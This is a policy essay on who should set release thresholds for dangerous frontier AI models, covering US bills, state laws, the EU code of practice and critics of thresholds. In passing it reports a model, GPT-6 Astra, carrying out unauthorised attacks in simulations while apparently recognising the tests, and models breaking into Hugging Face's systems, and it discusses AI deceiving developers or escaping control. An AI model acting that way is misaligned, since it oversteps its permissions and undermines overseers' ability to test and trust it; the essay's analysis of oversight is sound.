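Even if every company meant well and none competed for profit, the most optimistic one would tend to set the standard for release. Suppose five companies have similar models, all too dangerous to release, and each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and the risk grows with the number of companies that can build the model.

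A single regulator with the same error rate would allow the dangerous release only 10% of the time, but it would do worse with safe models. If the regulator and each of the five companies have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, all five companies will withhold it only once in 100,000 cases, while the regulator will keep it from everyone in one case out of ten. A common threshold replaces many separate mistakes with fewer, larger ones. That is a good trade when a wrong release could kill thousands of people and a wrong refusal delays a useful model by a few months, but a poor one when the harms are closer to equal.

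The argument also assumes that the companies' models are about equally capable. A careless company two years behind the leaders does not decide anything for them. In April 2026 the assumption was close to true, since OpenAI released a model of similar hacking ability within weeks of Anthropic's refusal to release its own. Anthropic's caution still gave selected defenders some time to repair their software, but OpenAI's decision determined how much.

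Companies could try to solve this problem by agreement, but a pact among competitors to keep products off the market risks breaking antitrust law, and any company that left the pact could profit from the others' restraint. A standards body, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to set up by September, can exclude a company that ignores its rules but cannot forbid a sale. Governments can, though only for companies under their jurisdiction. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio insisted that every company must comply with future restrictions and compared the task to managing nuclear weapons. Because no single government can bind every company, his argument depends on an international agreement.

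### The comparison with drug approval

Bengio usually compares AI models to products that need permission before sale. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a July interview with GZERO Media, he said developers should have to show a government or independent scientists that a model is safe before release, as makers of planes, meat, cars and drugs do. Drugs fit his argument much better than cars, which are a poor example in the United States because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards.

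American drug law shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers in two stages. In 1937 the liquid medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could then sell the drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Since 1962 they have had to show that the drug works and wait for the agency's approval. The choice between these rules matters for AI because an understaffed agency lets products through under the 1938 rule but delays them under the 1962 rule.

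The FDA also regulates drugs before they are ready for sale. After testing a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, a company needs clearance to try it on people. Human trials usually begin with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients, and many of the later trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Bengio's demand that developers show a system is safe to train, as well as safe to deploy, resembles the clearance needed to begin human trials. The company runs and pays for the trials, but the FDA can examine the data and inspect the places where they were produced. A similar agency for AI would not need to run every test itself, as long as it could see all the results, including those a developer would prefer to leave out.

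The comparison with drug approval is weakest on evidence. A drug is a fixed substance that the company tests for a stated use, whereas people put a general-purpose model to uses its developer never considered. Patients in a drug trial agree to take a risk, and any harm shows up in the patients themselves. Researchers cannot give a model to terrorists to see whether it helps them start an epidemic. Regulators would have to infer the danger from safer substitutes, such as tests of whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work.

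Another difference from drugs is that a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use. Jackson described a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks during simulations and often seemed to know that they were simulations. Robert Kirk of the institute still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model had attacked targets it described as real. Bengio accepts that tests have limits, which is why he puts the burden of proof on the developer. But if no available test can settle whether a model is safe, that burden amounts to a ban until a better test exists.

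The FDA's safety standard is also less strict than Bengio's. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects when the benefits to patients outweigh them, so it will accept a far more toxic drug for cancer than for headaches. An AI agency that worked the same way would have to count the benefits of a release and decide whose benefits justify whose risks. It would also have to work much faster, since drug trials take years and OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

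### Bills in Congress

U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, the department would have 90 days to do so, and the fine for non-compliance would be at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure.

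Commentators disagree about whether the department could block a release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on deployment until a model meets the bill's safety criteria. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) found no regulatory oversight power in the bill, but argued that the duty to hand over information, backed by a penalty, would amount to regulation in practice.

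The narrower reading is more convincing, because the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation each year on how to oversee these systems, which suggests the sponsors left the permanent rules for later. On that reading, a developer must let the government test its model, but the model does not have to pass. The compute threshold determines who takes part, and there is no capability or risk threshold for keeping a model off the market. The fine may also be too small, since at the minimum rate it comes to $365 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could decide to pay.

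A broader U.S. Senate draft by Republican Marsha Blackburn also includes a mandatory evaluation programme for advanced AI. The original bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

The main bill in the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came later and takes a different approach. It would provide for "Federal oversight of the development and deployment" of frontier AI. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. They took its core from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier.

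That draft did not contain a common release threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would require large developers to write and publish a framework that covers catastrophic-risk thresholds and the measures they take to reduce the risk. This requirement largely repeats state laws already in force, which let each developer choose its own thresholds, and would extend that approach nationwide.

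Anthropic has proposed a stronger power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan for a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, included an evaluator that could not block anything. The institute observed that most of what OpenAI's plan would need to work, including definitions of the thresholds, did not exist yet.

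A bipartisan Senate bill may follow. Newsquawk (2026), citing the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had come close to proposing one on the risks of advanced AI before disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. This Congress must pass any such bill by early January 2027, or its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A bill that passes would normally need the signature of President Trump, who dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes" in September.

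### Slow rules and minimum compliance

A common objection is that AI changes faster than governments can write rules. Bengio partly agrees. In his October essay, he did not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, which was updated in October 2025, nine months after the first edition. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes the explanation for the interim update, which was that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". By early December 2026, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had been in committee for more than fourteen months. In that time, OpenAI went from first treating a model as High for cybersecurity to releasing one it rated Critical.

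The objection is strongest against a law that sets a fixed number. A compute threshold may miss a dangerous model that needed little training, and it may keep covering models long after their abilities have become ordinary. An approval system has less of this problem. For drugs, the statute sets the general standard and the FDA decides what evidence each product needs. An AI agency could likewise ask about a new kind of cyberattack as soon as its experts learned of it. But an agency that can change its questions that quickly can also more easily favour one company or punish another.

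Delay also matters less if the developer must prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Slow work by the agency then holds up the release, which gives the developer a strong reason to help it move faster. If the government had to prove that the model was dangerous, slow work would instead make release more likely. Bengio's proposal therefore addresses the worry about dangerous models getting through, but it also delays useful ones.

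Another worry is that companies will do only what a common threshold requires. Anthropic, for example, might release a model that its executives would otherwise have withheld, because the model had passed a government test. The risk depends on how strict the threshold is. In SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks, the median company scored about half as high as Anthropic, and Anthropic scored well below a combination of every company's best practices. A law that required only the median would improve the weaker half but give the leader an excuse to relax, while a law that required the combined best practices would force every company to improve.

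Anthropic's framework gives some reason to think that a common rule could raise standards even at leading companies. The framework describes measures that Anthropic will not promise to adopt alone. If the company means what it wrote about them, a law requiring them of every developer would lead it to do more than it does now.

Lawmakers can also give companies a reason to go beyond the minimum. Under Bengio's plan, developers would need liability insurance, and insurers could charge less for models with better safeguards, even among models that met the legal standard. This works only if victims can still sue over a model that the government approved for release. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many lawsuits under state law, but in 2009 it allowed a patient to sue over the warnings on a drug whose label the FDA had approved.

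The same choice arises over state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. A state that wanted stricter rules than Washington's could then be unable to impose them.

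## The case for thresholds set by companies or a standards body

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to set its own thresholds, publish them and keep to them. These state laws, which the Great American AI Act would override, do not tell developers which models they may release. Supporters of this approach want government to oversee the setting of thresholds without writing them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another version in July 2026, in which a standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the government would write the tests.

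### Reasons to leave the thresholds to others

Developers know their models better than outsiders do. OpenAI, for example, knew that GPT-6 Astra might have seen the answers to a hacking test, so it wrote a new test. An agency with a fixed test might have recorded Astra's perfect score without knowing whether to trust it. This is a good reason to have developers design and run many of the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because they have no special knowledge of how much danger other people will accept.

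The science also changes quickly. Anthropic revised its framework in 2026 faster than any legislature could have. Starting in January 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the legal definition of a frontier model, but only the Legislature can change it. However, a company that can revise its thresholds quickly can also move one just as its newest model approaches it.

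A third argument is that nobody yet knows the best way to set a threshold, so it helps if several companies try different ways. SaferAI's scoring gives this some support, because a combination of every company's best practices scored well above the best single company. Different companies had evidently found different good ideas, and a government that had copied one framework into law would have missed the rest. But such an experiment is useful only if outsiders can compare the results, and if it goes badly wrong, it may harm people who have no connection to the company.

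Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It argued that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading companies already did, and would add financial penalties for companies that broke their commitments.

### What the three state laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set their thresholds, what they do when a model reaches them, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased models from theft. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

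The most important clause makes the framework binding. If a large developer does not follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about it, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that broke its Seoul commitments faced no penalty.

SB 53 also requires developers to consider catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore appears to exclude attacks in which a hacker closely directs a model, although that kind of misuse was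 a large part of the worry about Mythos Preview.

The definition usefully excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss dangerous information just because a competitor's model already provides it. The definition specifies how bad the incident must be, but each company decides how likely it must be before withholding a model.

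New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 and follow California's approach. The table compares the main requirements for large developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
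| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Common release threshold | None | None | None |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. In California, an event usually counts as an incident only if somebody has died or been hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm, which can be property damage alone if it exceeds $1 billion. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the break-in alone would probably not have met that definition. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities in California,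 and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same deadline in Illinois.

Illinois goes furthest. Its House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the annual audit the most significant difference from the other two states. The auditor must be competent and free of conflicts of interest. The developer must also publish a redacted report within 30 days, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a software distributor. An earlier version of California's SB 53, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also required annual audits, but the Legislature removed the requirement. Those audits would have begun in 2030, which would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

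Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. That is an improvement, but the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company with a weak threshold could pass every year.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. If a new model brings in $100 million a month, a $1 million fine equals about seven hours of sales. Only the state attorneys general can seek these fines, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly prevent private citizens from suing under their laws. The laws therefore depend heavily on companies' fear of public embarrassment.

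### The bans that California and New York dropped

California and New York came close to banning dangerous releases. In August 2024 California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have barred developers from releasing a large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

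An earlier version of SB 1047 was stricter than the final bill, which required only reasonable care. *RE: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces a clause from the earlier version under which a developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk.

The ban would have applied the same rule to every covered developer, but the rule contained no number. Courts typically define words like "unreasonable" case by case, as they do in negligence law. A developer would have had to guess before a release what counted as unreasonable, and a judge might have told it years later whether it had guessed correctly. The threshold could have changed with the science, but it would have been hard to follow.

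Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether people would use a model in high-risk settings. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Californian members of Congress had opposed the bill.

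Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not fully explain why he signed SB 53 exactly a year later, after convening a group of experts. SB 53 also covers only models that need a great deal of computing power, but it dropped SB 1047's ban and faced much less opposition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, although some industry groups still opposed it. SB 1047's opponents probably objected more to its duties than to its scope.

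New York also dropped a ban on releasing dangerous models and settled on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if its release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Technology companies lobbied against that version, and Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York and California to share a standard. She signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the highest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

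### The European code of practice

The European Union also lets developers set their own thresholds, but its supervisor has much more power than an American attorney general. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. The code's safety chapter covers developers of models with "systemic risk", which usually means those above the EU's compute threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the EU can also designate smaller models directly, which would meet part of Newsom's objection.

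For each serious risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control, a developer that signs must define measurable tiers based largely on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached. The developer then explains how it will decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures to reduce it, which can include withholding the model or withdrawing it from sale. It may go ahead only once the risk is acceptable.

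The developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The developer does not need the office's approval before release, and the report is normally due only by the day of release. But the office can demand documents and test the model itself. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

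The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short to show how strictly the office will judge a company's tiers. If it told one developer that a threshold was too loose, others would probably tighten theirs to avoid being told the same. Europe could end up with something like a common threshold this way without writing one down. However, recalling a model with open weights would do little.

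### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would eventually control which frontier models reach the US market. The industry would provide most of the funding so that the body could hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The federal government would oversee the body, and federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

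The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain levels would count as a frontier model, regardless of where it was made or whether its weights were open. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests, which might change every quarter, would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, attempts to bypass safeguards and signs of deception. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

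Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That would create a common release threshold, differing from Bengio's proposal only in who writes it. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. He did not explain who would decide that the tests were reliable, or by when. That decision would make the voluntary scheme binding, and the companies paying for the body would have a reason to delay it.

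In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the watchdog would be running before the end of the year. Two days later, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that he, Amodei and Altman all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

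Hassabis takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA uses fees from its members to write and enforce rules, license professionals and watch the markets for manipulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

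FINRA has power because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer that disliked its results could still release the model. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. An AI body might depend on five or six companies for most of its budget, and each would know the others' staff well.

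Self-regulation in finance has had serious failures. FINRA and its predecessor regulated Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, the largest Ponzi scheme in history. The case shows that a regulator close to an industry can trust the wrong people, but not that a government agency would have done better, since the SEC also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings.

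American courts also limit the power of private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court found that the Constitution probably does not allow a private organisation to end a company's business on its own authority. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would face the same problem. A federal agency would have to review its refusals and would need the expertise to understand them.

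### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic would leave the testing to private evaluators and let a court decide whether to block a model. Its June 2026 plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let government block a deployment. The plan would cover developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The power in the bill was much narrower than many people had expected from the June plan.

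Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a test under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

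Unlike the three state laws, the draft sets the same threshold for everyone. It took the numbers from California's definition of catastrophic risk, but uses them to determine what the government can stop rather than what a company must assess. The word "imminent" makes the test very hard to meet at the time of a release, so it suits a model that has already escaped better than one that a company is about to sell. A rating of Critical would not have been enough to block GPT-6 Astra, for example, because Commerce would have needed evidence that somebody would soon cause a disaster with it despite OpenAI's filters.

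*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) set out safety advocates' objections to the draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so the people with the least technical knowledge would make the final technical judgement. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

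Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves as qualified, and the companies they evaluated could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, which would require evaluators to meet standards and hold a licence. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set such standards or define what counts as a safe model. It would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. However, Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

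Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed a safeguard against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the court process to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. He promised clearer wording on state laws, including a role for states in setting standards for evaluators, and thought it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold.

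Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, since the government had ordered it to suspend Fable 5 in June. But Mowshowitz pointed out that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the same approach for AI, with the government acting at once and the company able to challenge the order quickly in court. That would protect the public from a dangerous delay and keep a mistaken order from staying in place for long. It fits the irreversible risks of frontier AI better than Anthropic's draft does.

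### Whether publication leaves the thresholds as uneven as before

Critics of the publish-and-comply approach can point out that in April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview while OpenAI released a model with similar hacking skills. The law did nothing to align the two decisions. A company could also copy xAI's 2025 test, which measured only how often a model refused, and still comply with the law by publishing a threshold based on that test and following it.

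Making promises binding can also discourage companies from making them, because a developer that commits to less has fewer commitments to break. Anthropic's February rewrite, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, moved some demanding measures from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. The company cited competition, and there is no evidence that the law played any part, but a cautious lawyer could advise any developer to commit to less. Under the law, a company can also loosen a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish its reasons for the change up to 30 days after making it.

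Supporters reply that uneven thresholds are less worrying when they are public. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published nothing, whereas a large developer covered by SB 53 must publish a framework or face a fine. Researchers can then compare the frameworks, customers and journalists can ask why one is weaker, and legislators can copy the best. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved to similar release arrangements soon after their disagreement in April, although nobody had ordered them to.

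This reply is persuasive for companies that care about their reputation with researchers and large customers. It is weaker for a developer that has fallen behind and would gain more from an early release than it would lose in reputation. Publication also works slowly, because outsiders need time to find the weak threshold and the company needs time to respond. A supervisor with the EU's powers could shorten that delay by telling a company that its threshold is too loose. The California and New York laws give nobody that job, and Illinois's auditors will not have it either when they start work in 2028.

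## The case against release thresholds

Bengio, Hassabis and the leading companies disagree about who should set a release threshold, but they all assume that withholding a dangerous model makes people safer. Some researchers and technology executives doubt this, arguing that attackers will soon get the same abilities elsewhere, that defenders need the strongest models too, or that enforcing a limit would give governments too much power. An alternative is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. Few of these critics object to every threshold, and several would accept a short delay before a dangerous model becomes widely available.

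### Resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger from AI depends on how people use it and how well society can cope. They set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will take decades to transform the economy. A normal technology can still be important in their view, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They wanted governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

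Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because a hacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance (whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more) and on what society does to shift it.

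Opponents of release thresholds use software security as their main example. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of inputs and find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. In biology, someone with a model's advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make the materials harder to get by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous substances, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

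The comparison with fuzzers is useful but incomplete. A skilled person usually has to turn a flaw found by a fuzzer into an attack, whereas GPT-6 Astra could find the flaw and build the attack itself. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and by June the organisations in Project Glasswing were finding flaws faster than they could check and repair them. A small hospital with nobody to install updates would benefit even less.

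Kapoor and Narayanan object to limits on release partly because they consider them unfair. Such limits restrict companies because of harm that has not happened yet, and take useful tools from the public to stop a few criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extreme if it also bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order. A release threshold passed by Congress would not bypass that process.

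Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that limits would work for long. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They think that if limits can delay attackers by only a few months, preparing for the attacks is more urgent. A country that relied on limits alone would be badly exposed if somebody found a much cheaper way to train a model.

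Kapoor and Narayanan concede a lot about the risks. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage. Schools, hospitals and power grids face a similar danger from AI now. They accept that restricting access to the strongest models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* had been more hopeful about catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

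By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were closer to people who worry about rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They supported a broad set of defences and described resilience as the most neglected. They expected highly capable models to remain widely available, so they thought society would need other protections. That is a strong argument for spending more on resilience, but it does not show that a release threshold would be useless.

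The resilience argument would be much weaker if AI began to improve itself rapidly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that this would happen within two to ten years and would overturn the 2025 essay's assumptions about what AI cannot do. Kapoor and colleagues now take the possibility seriously but doubt it is close, because when they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If agents began to pass such tests regularly, that would be good evidence that society had less time to adapt than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

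### How much time a delay can give

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. She wants governments to use that time to stockpile protective equipment, build better systems for detecting disease and help infrastructure companies improve their security. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, but thinks trying to keep an ability out of circulation indefinitely would fail.

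Suppose hospitals need twelve months to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack after the first closed model capable of it appears, and an open-weight model with the same capability follows five months later. The hospitals would be exposed for seven months. A threshold that delayed the open-weight model by three months would cut this to four. The threshold would achieve nothing if the hospitals needed only four months to prepare, or if a foreign developer ignored it and published a similar model on the original date, which is a real possibility after China's Kimi K3.

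The case for relying on resilience alone would therefore fail if defences usually took longer to build than open-weight models took to catch up, and if a rule could slow the spread of those models. The first condition already looks plausible for cyberattacks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, put the open-weight models' lag at only a few months, and small public bodies often take longer to replace old software. It is much less certain that a rule could slow the models' spread.

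Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail if progress is very fast and several new threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse, so it does not apply to thresholds for the risk of AI systems escaping human control. She is less confident that adaptation would help there, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people. Her argument is strongest against a permanent ban on releasing models with a particular ability, and weaker against a delay of a few months, which could be well worthwhile.

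### Open access for defenders

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, became the most prominent defender of open weights in July 2026, as officials in Washington debated how to respond to Kimi K3. He used his first post on X to share a letter signed by 25 companies (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, after meeting two senators, he told reporters that "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety". *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which quotes the remark, also points out that cheaper models could bring more money to hardware makers. Huang may be right, but his interest in selling chips is a reason to look for better evidence than his word.

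Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. It adds that open weights let many teams study a model and repair its faults, while a few closed models could become single points of failure for everyone who depends on them. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that would rule out any threshold meant to prevent the first catastrophe.

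The best evidence for this argument is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The News reported that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Filters on closed models often cannot distinguish an attacker from a defender, since both may ask how to exploit the same flaw. A company under attack has no time to apply for special access, but it could apply beforehand through the verification programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run. The episode supports fast and generous access for defenders at least as strongly as it supports giving the same model to everyone.

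Open weights let attackers modify a model to remove its safeguards, an ability defenders do not need. *Media Monitor* describes how easily researchers have retrained safe open models to comply with harmful requests. In September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Yoshua Bengio likewise warned on his website that open-weight models create additional risks as they become more capable.

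The argument for equal access would be much weaker if successful attacks rose after the release of a strong open-weight model and stayed high while defenders used the same model. If attacks rose briefly and then fell below their earlier level, that would support Huang. Nobody should wait for similar evidence in biology, because even if a model that helped design a virus could also help design a vaccine, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine while the virus spread.

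### Concentration of power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power. Her argument is better than Huang's in one respect, because it does not depend on defenders gaining more than attackers. If only a few companies can offer the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purpose, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

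Open weights also let scientists study a model without the developer's permission. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and would benefit from such rules, so outsiders should be wary when either company helps write them.

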